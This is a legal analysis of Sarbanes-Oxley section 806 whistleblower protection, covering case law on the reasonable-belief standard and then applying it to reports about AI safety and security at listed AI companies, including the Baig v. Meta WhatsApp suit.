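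The receptionist should still mention investors if she truthfully can, because a judge may prefer the narrow reading. Suppose the chain charges 200,000 guests $150 each for damage they didn't cause, and includes the $30 million in its published revenue. The fraud on guests would then also give shareholders a false revenue figure. A New York court accepted a similar argument in *Gladitsch v. Neo@Ogilvy* (2012), which the Second Circuit cites with approval. The employee said that the company had deliberately overbilled IBM, its largest client, and the court allowed the claim to proceed because the overbilling could damage that relationship and inflate reported revenue. A private contractor's employee would still face the limits in *Gibney* and *Anthony*.

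### What counts as a reasonable belief

For a belief to be reasonable, the employee must actually have held it (the subjective requirement), and it must be one that a reasonable person in the same position could have held (the objective requirement).

An insincere accusation fails the subjective half. If a finance manager thinks her company's accounts are correct but accuses the company of fraud to gain an advantage in a bonus dispute, she has no protection, even if auditors later find fraud.

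The employee must also believe that the violation is of a kind the Act covers, though she need not know which law it breaks. In 2010, the Second Circuit rejected a Philips employee's claim because he hadn't alleged that he reasonably believed he was reporting securities fraud rather than misconduct over patents. Two lawyers in Nevada who also reported a patent problem, but connected it to the price of a merger, won their case.

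When the Administrative Review Board decides whether an employee's belief was objectively reasonable, it considers the employee's training and experience, so an expert has to meet a higher standard than a beginner.

Suppose a company records the sale of 600 refrigerators in December, but all 600 are still in its warehouse in January. A forklift driver could reasonably suspect fraud. An accountant should know that accounting standards sometimes allow a company to record a sale before delivery, for example if the customer asked the company to store the goods and the company has set them aside. If the accountant had seen the customer's written request and had no other reason for doubt, the same suspicion would probably be unreasonable. In *Parexel International v. Feliciano* (2008), a federal court in Pennsylvania considered an employee's limited education and noted that it might have expected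 more of a legal expert.

An employee who meets both halves of the test can be protected even if they are wrong about the facts, the law or both. Section 806 uses the words "reasonably believes", and a belief can be reasonable but false. If the belief had to be true, employees would have to complete an investigation before speaking to anyone, often without access to the documents they needed. The Employment Law Group, a whistleblower law firm, quotes the Ninth Circuit's statement that success does not depend on the employee's "ability to show any actual fraud".

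But good faith alone is not enough. In the case that became *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013), the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argued that it should be, and the Third Circuit replied that good faith concerns only the subjective half of the test, whether the employee actually held the belief. In another case, according to the Second Circuit (2024), the Board in June 2023 upheld a finding that a former employee of the insurer Maiden had neither an actual belief nor a reasonable one.

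Judges often leave it to a hearing or a jury to decide whether the employee's belief was objectively reasonable, because that depends on what the employee knew and how people in that job think. This helps employees, since an employer is more likely to settle a case that it can't get dismissed before a hearing or trial.

### The test in Platone

For several years the Board required more than a reasonable belief. In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), it held that a report must relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed violations. Stacey Platone, a labour relations manager at an airline, had reported irregularities in payments to pilots for flights they missed on union business. The Board rejected her claim, adding that her report did not even approximate the elements of securities fraud that an investor must prove under Rule 10b-5. The Fourth Circuit upheld the decision in 2008.

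The phrase came from the Energy Reorganization Act, a nuclear safety law. That law protects several specific acts, such as telling an employer about a violation, and then "any other action" that carries out the law's purposes. Courts worried that those words could cover almost anything, so they required a definite and specific connection with nuclear safety. Section 806 has no such open-ended clause and lists the violations that count, so the reason for the extra test did not apply.

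Several appeals courts adopted the test anyway, including the Ninth Circuit in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009). Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, the lawyers in Nevada, worked for International Game Technology, a slot machine maker that had merged with Anchor Gaming. One of Anchor's most valuable assets was a patent on a bonus wheel. According to the law firm KMTG, Shawn found that Anchor's patent lawyers had known before the merger about an older Australian machine, which he thought made the patent invalid. If it did, Anchor was worth less than International Game Technology had believed. He suspected that Anchor's executives had concealed this.

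The Van Asdales took their concerns to the company's top lawyer, who decided three days later to dismiss Shawn and dismissed Lena shortly afterwards. A trial judge ruled for the company without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the couple had reported suspected securities fraud specifically enough, even though they had not cited any law. *9th Circuit Allows SOX Whistleblower Claim to Go Forward* (2009), on Jim Hamilton's blog, reports that Judge Jay Bybee stressed that the court was "not suggesting" that anyone had committed fraud. A jury later found for the couple, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's judgment in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2011) awarded them about $2.2 million in damages, before interest and legal fees.

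So an employee could pass the test in *Platone*, at least before sympathetic judges. But the Van Asdales were lawyers who had studied the patent and knew its importance to the merger, and people lower in a company usually know less of the relevant facts.

### Sylvester v. Parexel

Two employees of Parexel, a listed company that tests drugs for their manufacturers, were in that position. The Board accepted their account as true for the purposes of the appeal. In March 2006 Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse in Baltimore, noticed that four patients' charts in a study for AstraZeneca did not show when staff had given certain cognitive tests. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. The study's coordinator told Neuschafer that this was "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, a department manager, reported the false times to a supervisor the next day. In May she reported false times for blood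 samples, which can ruin an analysis of how the body processes a drug.

Parexel dismissed Sylvester in June as "not a team player". It dismissed Neuschafer in August, and a manager explained that her personality did not fit in.

Neither woman had mentioned securities or shareholders when she complained, and in 2007 a Labor Department judge rejected both claims largely for that reason. He also thought any fraud on investors was speculative until a regulator acted. But Parexel had told its shareholders that it strictly followed the official standards for clinical trials. Its clients could cancel on 30 to 60 days' notice, and some contracts brought in a good deal of its revenue. If AstraZeneca learned of the false data, Parexel could lose the revenue and its reputation. The women also alleged that the company had sent the false data by mail and over the internet, which would suggest mail and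 wire fraud against its clients.

In May 2011 the Administrative Review Board reversed the judge's ruling and sent the cases back to him. It called the test in *Platone* inappropriate and relied instead on the wording of section 806. An employee doesn't have to prove or approximate the elements of fraud, mention shareholders, or wait until the violation has happened. The employee also doesn't have to tell the employer why the belief is reasonable, and can explain that later in the legal complaint.

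Two of the four Board members wrote separately because they thought the majority had not clearly abolished the old test. They would have treated a report's precision as one piece of evidence among others. A vague complaint might suggest, for example, that the employee didn't believe there was a violation, or that the employer didn't understand the complaint. The Board settled the question in several decisions later that year, saying plainly that the old test was inconsistent with the statute.

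### How the appeals courts received Sylvester

According to Crowell & Moring's *Third Circuit Upholds Reduced Pleading Requirements for SOX Whistleblowers* (2013), the Third Circuit was the first appeals court to adopt the Board's new approach. Jeffrey Wiest had worked in Tyco Electronics' accounting department for about 31 years. The company's former parent, Tyco International, was notorious for the extravagance of its chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski. The law firm Orrick says a court convicted him in 2005 of looting nearly $100 million, some of it spent on lavish company retreats.

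In 2008 Wiest refused to process a payment for a $350,000 event at a resort in the Bahamas, with "Mermaid Greeters" and costumed pirates. He e-mailed his supervisor that it was wrong to record the whole cost as advertising, and that part of it might be taxable income for the guests. Managers then found that the five-day event included one 90-minute business meeting. They concluded that the original plan would have misstated the accounts and produced a fraudulent tax deduction. Wiest also questioned several other expenses. The company put him under investigation in 2009, partly over two basketball tickets, and dismissed him in 2010.

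The Third Circuit considered each report separately, which makes its decision unusually useful as a guide:

| Wiest's report | Could it be protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The event in the Bahamas | Yes | He foresaw false accounts and a false tax deduction, and knew of similar conduct under Kozlowski |
| A conference in Virginia | Yes | A finance chief who could approve only $100,000 had approved an event costing more than three times as much, without the chief executive |
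| A conference in Las Vegas | No | The request only lacked paperwork, and the tax department later approved it |
| A holiday party and a baby shower | No | He said that he "raised questions" but not what they were |

The judges were willing to infer a lot from the second report. Wiest had described a breach of the company's own spending rules, which was not obviously fraud. The majority reasoned that people who approve their own entertainment spending may be hiding personal income, and that Kozlowski's history made it natural to suspect this at Tyco.

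Judge Kent Jordan dissented. He argued that an employer can retaliate against a whistleblower only if it knows that someone has blown the whistle, so the employee's words matter, not "what is locked inside the plaintiff's mind". A manager who gets an e-mail about the correct tax category for a party has no reason to think of securities fraud.

The majority agreed that the report must relate "in an understandable way" to a listed law, but not that it must mention every element of fraud. That is a sensible compromise, though Jordan's concern about Wiest's rather technical e-mails was reasonable. Wiest eventually lost in February 2016, when the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case in a ruling about why he was fired.

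Christian Nielsen lost his case at the first stage. He worked, apparently in Dubai, as a fire engineering manager for AECOM, a large engineering company. He told managers that one of his subordinates was letting staff mark fire safety designs as approved when no one had reviewed them. The managers held meetings but did nothing else. Nielsen said he could not stay unless they solved the problem, and AECOM dismissed him in June 2011.

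The Second Circuit agreed with the Board that the test in *Platone* was wrong, because many employees have no training in recognising which conduct is illegal. But it held that Nielsen's belief was unreasonable even under the easier test. He had described no scheme to take money or property, so there was no mail or wire fraud. As for fraud against shareholders, he hadn't said that any federal law required the review, that AECOM had submitted the designs to anyone outside, or that the designs were for an important project. He hadn't specified a hazard either. He said the practice exposed the company to "extreme financial risk", but gave no facts to support this.

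Nielsen's case and the one against Parexel both involved false safety or medical records, but Sylvester and Neuschafer connected those records to investors. They identified the clients, the importance of their contracts and a statement to shareholders that the false records contradicted. Nielsen would have had a much stronger claim if he had known that the designs were for AECOM's largest project and that the company had told investors its engineers checked every design.

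### Materiality, intent and future violations

Courts still disagree about how closely a report must resemble a complete case of fraud. The Administrative Review Board does not require the employee to show that the problem was material, though it accepts that some complaints may be too trivial to qualify. The Fourth Circuit had already held in *Welch v. Chao* (2008) that section 806 itself has no materiality requirement. In *Nielsen*, the Second Circuit said that it was "less certain" about the Board's view and that an employee's belief cannot be "wholly untethered" from the listed laws.

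Materiality matters more for some categories than for others. Suppose a manager at a company with $2 billion in annual profit disguises a $40,000 family holiday as a business trip. Few investors would care about 0.002% of the profit, so a claim based on securities fraud would be weak. But the SEC's rule against falsifying a company's books has no minimum amount. An employee would therefore have a better argument if they reported the holiday as a false entry in the accounts than if they reported it as a deception of investors.

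Intent is harder for an employee to judge because it depends on what other people were thinking. The First Circuit said in *Day v. Staples* (2009) that an employee's theory of shareholder fraud must at least approximate the elements of securities fraud, including intent. The Third Circuit expressly rejected that approach in *Wiest*, holding that an employee's ignorance about one element is relevant but not decisive. The Sixth Circuit also followed the Board in *Rhinehimer v. U.S. Bancorp Investments* (2015), which concerned a report of unsuitable trades in an elderly client's account.

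The Third and Sixth Circuits' position fits the statute better. An employee who sees two sets of sales figures usually can't tell whether someone made a mistake or lied, and an early report is the best way to find out. But an employee in Boston, which is in the First Circuit, would be wise to write down any sign of intent, such as a manager's instruction to keep the second set from the auditors.

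The Board protects a report of a violation that has not yet happened if the employee reasonably believes, based on known facts, that it "is likely to happen". The Third Circuit agreed in Wiest's case, reasoning that it would make little sense to force an employee who knows of an imminent fraud to wait for it. The judge in the Parexel case and the trial judge in Wiest's had both required a violation that had already happened.

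Suppose a sales director e-mails his team on Wednesday, telling them to backdate three contracts on Friday so that the revenue counts in the earlier quarter. An employee who objects on Thursday has reported a likely violation, but one who complains that the company's contract software would make backdating easy has only pointed out a risk. The software might itself breach the SEC's rules on internal controls, but the employee would need to argue that separately.

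### The end of deference to the Labor Department

The Board's decision in *Sylvester* carried particular weight because *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* overturned that doctrine, so employers can now ask judges to interpret "reasonably believes" afresh, as K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2025) explains. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, describes a different Labor Department case, in which an appeals court used this freedom to strike down a rule that a trial judge had upheld under *Chevron*.

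*Loper Bright* did not itself change the test for a reasonable belief in any circuit. The Supreme Court said it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. *Wiest* relied heavily on *Chevron* but remains binding in the Third Circuit unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. *Nielsen* is even more secure, since the Second Circuit deliberately avoided *Chevron* and followed the Board because it found the Board's reasoning persuasive.

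The Ninth Circuit's position is more difficult for employees. *Van Asdale* adopted the "definitively and specifically" test from *Platone* in deference to the Board, which has since abandoned that test. An employer in California could argue that *Loper Bright* preserves the older precedent and that the Board's new position now carries little weight. The employee could answer that the Ninth Circuit accepted the test only because the Board did, and that the words "definitively and specifically" are not in section 806. *Murray*, which ruled against adding requirements to the text, would support the employee here too. Even if the employer won this argument, a clear written report might meet the older test, since the Van Asdales met it without citing any law.

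*Loper Bright* is likely to matter most for questions that a circuit has not yet decided, such as whether mail or wire fraud must harm shareholders for a report of it to be protected.

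## When a report about AI safety or security qualifies

A report that an AI system is dangerous or badly secured qualifies under section 806 only if the employee reasonably believes the problem involves one of the six listed violations. The violation is usually a false statement to investors or a breach of an SEC disclosure rule. The closest case a court has considered concerns the security of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The court's first ruling, in March 2026, was against the employee.

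### What Attaullah Baig reported

Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp in 2021 and describes himself as its former head of security. He sued Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and four other managers on September 8, 2025. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* reproduces his complaint, and its allegations have not yet gone to trial.

Baig says a September 2021 exercise showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He says WhatsApp had no full list of the data it collected or the places it stored that data, and no round-the-clock team to detect break-ins. Attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day in 2022. WhatsApp had ten security engineers, by his count, while companies of similar size had about 200.

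By late 2024 his estimate of stolen accounts had risen to 500,000 a day. He extrapolated it from the results of a tool his team had built to help people recover their accounts. Meta released the tool to 5% of users, and it restored about 25,000 accounts a day. If attackers stole accounts from the other 95% at the same rate, the daily total would be 25,000 ÷ 0.05 = 500,000. The estimate would be too high if attackers stole accounts from the first 5% at a higher rate than from other users.

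Baig first took his concerns to a supervisor, about five times in a year. In the autumn of 2022 he presented them to about ten senior executives and warned of lawsuits and fines. Many of his warnings concerned a 2020 order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order required Meta, then called Facebook, to strengthen its privacy protections and came with a $5 billion penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. In March 2023 Baig wrote that WhatsApp was at risk of further legal action by the FTC, the SEC and other regulators. He says a supervisor then told him to stop writing that WhatsApp was breaking the order, because he was "not a lawyer".

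On January 2, 2024, he wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's top lawyer about breaches of the FTC order and SEC rules, and accused the central security team of falsifying reports. On November 27, he told the SEC that Meta had failed to inform investors of material cybersecurity risks, and a week later he told Zuckerberg about that report. On January 17, 2025, he complained to OSHA of retaliation. On February 10, Meta notified him that he was being dismissed for poor performance.

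Meta denies that it retaliated. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, called the suit "a familiar playbook" of a dismissed employee making distorted claims, according to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025). Another spokesman said that Baig was a software engineering manager and that other security staff were senior to him. Meta also produced letters in which OSHA rejected his complaint. OSHA wrote that his reports probably weren't objectively reasonable, and that Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. A federal court hears such a case afresh, so OSHA's opinion didn't decide the suit.

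### Why the court dismissed the claim

In his complaint, Baig connects his reports to section 806 in four ways. He says he reported breaches of SEC rules on internal controls and cybersecurity risks, securities fraud through false public statements about WhatsApp's security, breaches of the FTC order that might amount to shareholder fraud, and wire fraud through Meta's failure to protect data as it had promised.

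Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rejected all of this on March 23, 2026. She held that Baig had not sufficiently alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, and had not given facts on the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Gina Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026) adds that Beeler found no relation between his reports and internal accounting controls. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) quotes her as finding too few facts "to show that the plaintiff reported violations of SEC rules".

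A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the employee's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Beeler therefore made no finding on how secure WhatsApp was or why Meta fired Baig. She also allowed him to file a new version of his complaint. Meta has since asked her to permanently dismiss the fourth version, arguing that it repeats failed theories and still doesn't show that the managers responsible knew of his reports (Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

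The ruling is easiest to understand on the FTC order and wire fraud. An FTC order is not an SEC rule, and a company can break one without deceiving its shareholders. Leaving data badly protected isn't in itself a scheme to get money or property, so it isn't wire fraud. Baig's report to the SEC is harder to dismiss, because he said in it that Meta had kept material risks from investors. That part might have continued under the Third Circuit's looser test, but Beeler sits in California, where the Ninth Circuit has never formally dropped the stricter test from *Platone*.

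### SEC rules that link a technical problem to investors

Four sets of requirements matter most to an engineer, and each asks for something different.

The first concerns risk factors. A company must describe, in its prospectus and annual reports, the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. Proskauer's *SDNY Grants Motion to Dismiss SOX Retaliation Claim* describes a New York decision under which information is material if it would significantly alter the "total mix" available to investors. A warning can itself be misleading, for example if a company writes that hackers "could" steal its data when it knows they already have. Facebook's investors sued over a similar warning about the misuse of user data, because the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused it. The Ninth Circuit revived that part of their suit in 2023. In February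 2026, the trial court allowed some of their latest claims to go ahead (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026).

Under the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must not unreasonably delay that decision. Its annual report must also describe how it manages cybersecurity risks. The rules require disclosure but set no minimum standard of security. A company that has ten security engineers but needs 200 can comply if it describes its arrangements accurately, so an employee who reports only the shortage has not reported a violation of these rules.

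Disclosure controls are the procedures that bring information from the staff who have it to the people who write the company's filings. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, under the rule that requires these controls. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed hundreds of millions of documents, but the executives who made public statements about the flaw didn't know that staff had already found it. The SEC did not have to show that anyone had lied. That makes the rule attractive to AI workers, since test results can easily stay within a research team. But the rule covers only information that the company might have to disclose, so an employee still needs a reason why investors would want the result.

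The rule on internal accounting controls probably offers little help to engineers who report weak security. The Securities Exchange Act requires a company to make sure that people have "access to assets" only with management's permission. An AI developer's most valuable assets include its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. An engineer could therefore argue that failing to secure the weights violates the rule. The SEC made a similar argument about the source code of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. A New York judge rejected it in July 2024, holding that the requirement concerns financial accounting, and the SEC later dropped the case. Beeler's ruling on Baig's reports supports the same conclusion.

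This route is harder for employees on the West Coast, because the requirement is part of a statute and under *Wadler* the fifth category covers only rules that the SEC itself wrote. The SEC has its own rule on internal control over financial reporting, but it applies only once a company has had to file an annual report for the previous year, so it does not yet bind a company that first listed in 2026. An employee who didn't know this might still have a reasonable belief that the company had broken the rule, though a securities lawyer on the staff probably wouldn't.

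### Five reports at a listed AI company

The table applies these rules to five employees of a hypothetical publicly traded AI company in California with $20 billion in annual revenue. Each writes to their manager and loses their job a week later.

| What the employee reports | Closest category | Missing link | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model is dangerous, but the company has said nothing that this contradicts | Securities fraud | A misleading statement | Probably not |
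| The company told investors about safety tests that it never ran | Securities fraud, and an SEC rule (10b-5) | None, if the tests matter to investors | Probably |
| Intruders copied the weights of the main model, and the company has kept quiet | SEC cybersecurity rule | None, if the theft looks material | Probably |
| The company inflates its revenue or its models' scores | SEC accounting rules for revenue, securities fraud for scores | For scores, often a clear mention of investors | Yes for revenue; for scores, it depends on the wording |
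| The company broke a state AI safety law | None | A breach of federal law | Probably not |

### A dangerous model and no false statement

A tester finds that in 40 of 100 attempts, a new model gives working instructions for disabling a water plant's controls. The company releases the model anyway. Its filings warn in general terms that people may misuse its products. The tester tells her manager that the release is reckless.

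She may well be right, but recklessness towards the public isn't on the list. Silence usually isn't fraud either. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes one of the company's actual statements misleading. She could argue that the general warning is misleading, as Facebook's was, because the company knows how readily this model helps attackers. But the comparison is weak, because Facebook described something that had already happened as a possibility, and nobody has yet attacked a water plant with this model.

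She has a better argument under the rule on disclosure controls if she knows that her results never reached anyone who writes the filings. She would also need a reason why investors might care, which she might find in the company's contracts. Suppose a customer that pays $3 billion a year, or 15% of revenue, can cancel if a model fails a security test. A report that mentions this contract is much closer to the one in *Sylvester*, where false medical records put a company's largest clients at risk.

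### Safety tests that nobody ran

An AI company's annual report states that the company tests whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An employee who schedules the tests knows that the company released its March model without this test because the team was behind schedule. He writes to his manager that the annual report is false.

He has a specific statement and first-hand knowledge that it is untrue. Judges often treat remarks like "safety is our highest priority" as too vague for any investor to rely on, but whether a test took place is a question of fact. In September 2024, a court in the same district as Baig's let investors proceed with part of a suit against Meta over its statements about the consistent enforcement of its community standards and about Instagram's effect on young people, according to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2025). If investors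 can sue over such statements, an employee can reasonably suspect that a false one is fraud.

The company might say the omission was an oversight, so a message telling the team to skip the test and leave the wording alone would help the employee.

An Anthropic employee, for example, could compare the company's public statements with its conduct. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It has chapters on risk reports and on external review, and the latter covers the timing of reviews and what access reviewers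 get. An employee who knew that Anthropic had released a model without a review the policy required could compare the release with the policy. This example is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has skipped a required review.

Statements outside a prospectus can count too. The judge in the SolarWinds case let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website because investors could read it there. But a policy is mostly a set of plans. Dropping a promised review is fraud only if the company never meant to keep the promise or went on claiming that it had. An employee therefore has a stronger case when reporting a false claim about a past test than when reporting a broken commitment. The employee should also check which version of the policy was in force at the time.

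### Stolen model weights

On June 3 a security engineer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of the model that brings in $12 billion of her company's $20 billion in revenue. She tells her manager at once. Three weeks later nobody has decided whether the theft is material, and the manager tells her to stop asking. She replies that the company is hiding the theft from its shareholders.

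This is probably the strongest security report an AI worker could make. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes unauthorised access to information on the company's systems, and weights are information. A rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training, so the theft threatens 60% of the company's revenue. The four-day period hasn't started, because it runs from when the company decides the incident is material, but three weeks without a decision looks like unreasonable delay. If the next quarterly report warns that someone "could" steal the weights, she can add the argument that Facebook's investors used.

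The answer could change if the company had permission to delay disclosure. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, which is plausible for the theft of a powerful model. If the employee knew about such a delay, her belief that the silence was illegal would be unreasonable. The answer could also change if there had been no theft and she had reported only that 1,500 employees could copy the weights. She would then be in much the same position as Baig and would need something more, such as a sentence in the annual report saying that only a small group has access.

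### Inflated revenue and test scores

An AI company that counts $600 million of free trial credits as sales, overstating its revenue by about 3%, breaks the same rules as any other company that reports false revenue. An employee who objects is as well protected as an accountant at any listed company. Reporting small sums as shareholder fraud is riskier. An Illinois court ruled against a broker at the property company Jones Lang LaSalle because the amount at issue was immaterial, which made her belief in shareholder fraud unreasonable (Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026)). An employee who finds $2 million of false sales, or 0.01% of revenue, is safer reporting them as false entries in the company's books, where no minimum applies.

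Claims about what a product can do are more difficult, as Karl Wirth found when he was a senior vice president at the software company Salesforce. Salesforce planned to announce in September 2022 that its customer data platform worked in "real time". Wirth said the platform could collect data that fast but other necessary functions took hours, according to Counsel Stack's *Wirth v. Salesforce, Inc* (2024). Two weeks before the announcement, he wrote to a colleague that the platform was not real-time and would not be for another nine months. Salesforce dismissed him two days later.

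Judge Brian Murphy accepted that a jury could find Wirth's belief reasonable, because investors might buy shares in response to a false announcement. But he ruled against Wirth in 2026, holding that Wirth had only complained about deadlines, as employees often do, and so had given Salesforce no reason to suspect that he was reporting fraud. In *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026), Marsha Kazarosian, who represents employees, said a jury should have decided what Salesforce suspected. Rory Delaney, another whistleblower lawyer, advised employees to put their concerns in writing and explain how shareholders might be harmed.

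Kazarosian has a point. An executive who says that a major launch will promise something the product can't do has described most of the elements of a fraud, and Salesforce's managers would already have known that investors watch its launches. A California court was more favorable to the employee the same month in *Potyondy v. Pacific Coast Energy*. The production engineer in that case admitted that he had never reported "fraud", and his complaints were largely technical, but the court still left the question for trial, according to National Law Review's *SOX Whistleblower Claim Survives Summary Judgment Despite No Explicit Allegation of Fraud* (2026).

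The same problem can arise with AI benchmarks. Suppose the company is about to announce that its new agent completes 90% of a set of office tasks. An engineer knows that the score comes from giving the agent five attempts at each task and keeping the best one, and that the agent completes only 62% on a single attempt. If she writes that "the 90% number isn't ready", she sounds like Wirth. Her manager could hardly misunderstand her if she wrote instead that investors will think customers get 90% when they will get 62%.

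If the announcement explains the five attempts, the 90% figure is accurate and she probably has no reasonable belief in fraud, even if she finds it unhelpful.

### A breach of a state AI safety law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee at the imaginary company learns that managers have decided not to report a serious incident, and objects that this breaks the law.

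Section 806 covers only federal law, so an employee who reports a breach of a state incident-reporting law would have to argue that the breach also deceived shareholders. The small fine weakens that argument, since the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of the company's revenue. Baig reported breaches of a federal order that had come with a $5 billion penalty, a much stronger link to shareholders' money, and his first attempt still failed. The employee's report might still qualify if the company had told investors that it reported every incident, or if the incident itself was a material cyberattack.

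This employee needs section 806 less than the other four do, because California's general whistleblower statute covers his report. SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers reports of some catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. The tester who found the water plant instructions might qualify under SB 53 if the danger was serious enough.

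### Are safety risks a matter for investors?

Most of these answers depend on whether a danger to the public is also important to shareholders. The best legal argument that it can be comes from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. An unlikely disaster can therefore be material if it is large enough. If a lab worth $500 billion has a 2% chance of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, and the lawsuits and bans would destroy the company, its shareholders face an expected loss of $10 billion, which most of them would consider material.

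Some of the evidence comes from AI companies' own staff. City AM reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. According to the website The State of AI, the legal status of such warnings changes when a company goes public. A lab can discuss extinction in an interview with few consequences, but a risk factor in a prospectus is a formal statement of what managers believe could go wrong, and they can be liable for it.

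However, nearly every serious hazard would cost a company money if it became public, so this reasoning could turn any safety complaint into a report of fraud. The financial columnist Matt Levine often jokes that "everything is securities fraud". Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected similarly in 2023, when the SEC penalised Activision Blizzard for having no procedure to bring complaints of workplace misconduct to the people who wrote its filings. She thought the same logic would require companies to pass on all sorts of trivial information. Congress has also passed separate whistleblower laws for railway and food safety, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be unnecessary if section 806 already covered AI safety complaints.

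A narrower objection is that Hubinger's estimate is already public, so another employee who repeats it adds nothing to the "total mix" of information. The 2% in the example above is also a guess, and judges are wary of guesses, as in Nielsen's case against AECOM, where he had warned the company of financial risk without facts to support it.

The second side has the stronger argument when an employee reports only a danger. Materiality is just one element of fraud, and even an enormous risk involves no fraud unless the company has misled someone about it. But that requirement also makes it less likely that section 806 would become a general safety law. As long as courts require a misleading statement or a breach of a particular SEC rule, they can protect an employee who reports fabricated safety tests without protecting every engineer who thinks a release is unwise.

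The drawback is that employees' protection then depends on how much their company chooses to say. If a lab publishes only vague assurances instead of detailed safety claims, its staff have very little to check. Company lawyers already have reasons to prefer vague wording, because investors can sue over specific claims. SB 53 pushes large developers the other way by requiring them to publish a safety framework.

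## Who must receive the report

An employee who knows that her company has lied to investors about a safety test has a claim under section 806 only if she told someone on the statute's short list of recipients. The list includes her own manager but not journalists, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors because they had gone to the press.

### The three kinds of recipient

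Section 806, as published on GovInfo, covers reports to federal agencies such as the SEC and the FBI, to Congress, and to people inside the company who supervise the employee or have authority over misconduct. It doesn't require her to go to her manager before the government, or to find the agency that enforces the law in question. A report to the Federal Trade Commission about a false statement to shareholders fits the wording as well as a report to the SEC, though the SEC is more likely to act on it. Any member of Congress counts, including one from another state who sits on no relevant committee. According to OSHA, she can report orally or in writing, but a written report is much easier to prove.

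An employee can also qualify for protection by helping with an investigation that one of these recipients conducts. If the company's lawyers ask who cancelled a safety test, an engineer who tells them could be protected for that answer, even without ever having complained.

The separate clause on legal proceedings has no list of recipients. It extends to a case "about to be filed" if the employer knows of it. OSHA's worksheet includes a reasonable-belief question for reports but not for this clause.

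Testimony can be protected even if the employee gives it after leaving the company. In a case summarised by the U.S. Department of Labor, a vice president at the television company Dish Network objected to a marketing agency's invoices, which he thought were fraudulent. He said Dish forced him out, and he later gave evidence in a lawsuit between Dish and the agency. He then lost an offer to run a cricket channel after a Dish official objected to him. In 2015 a New York judge let his claim proceed. A former AI researcher who testifies in a shareholders' suit about a lab's safety claims could rely on the same reasoning if the lab then warned a new employer against hiring them.

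### Digital Realty v. Somers

Section 806's protection for internal reports is important because the other main federal law for securities whistleblowers, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, doesn't cover people who report only inside the company. Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects "whistleblowers", which it defines as people who give the SEC information about a securities violation. Employees who meet that definition get more generous terms than under Section 806. They can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department first, they have longer to sue, and they can recover double back pay.

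Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty Trust from 2010 to 2014, told senior executives that a senior vice president had hidden $7 million in cost overruns, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Rules That the Dodd-Frank Act’s Whistleblower*. The company fired him. Somers hadn't reported anything to the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He therefore sued only under Dodd-Frank.

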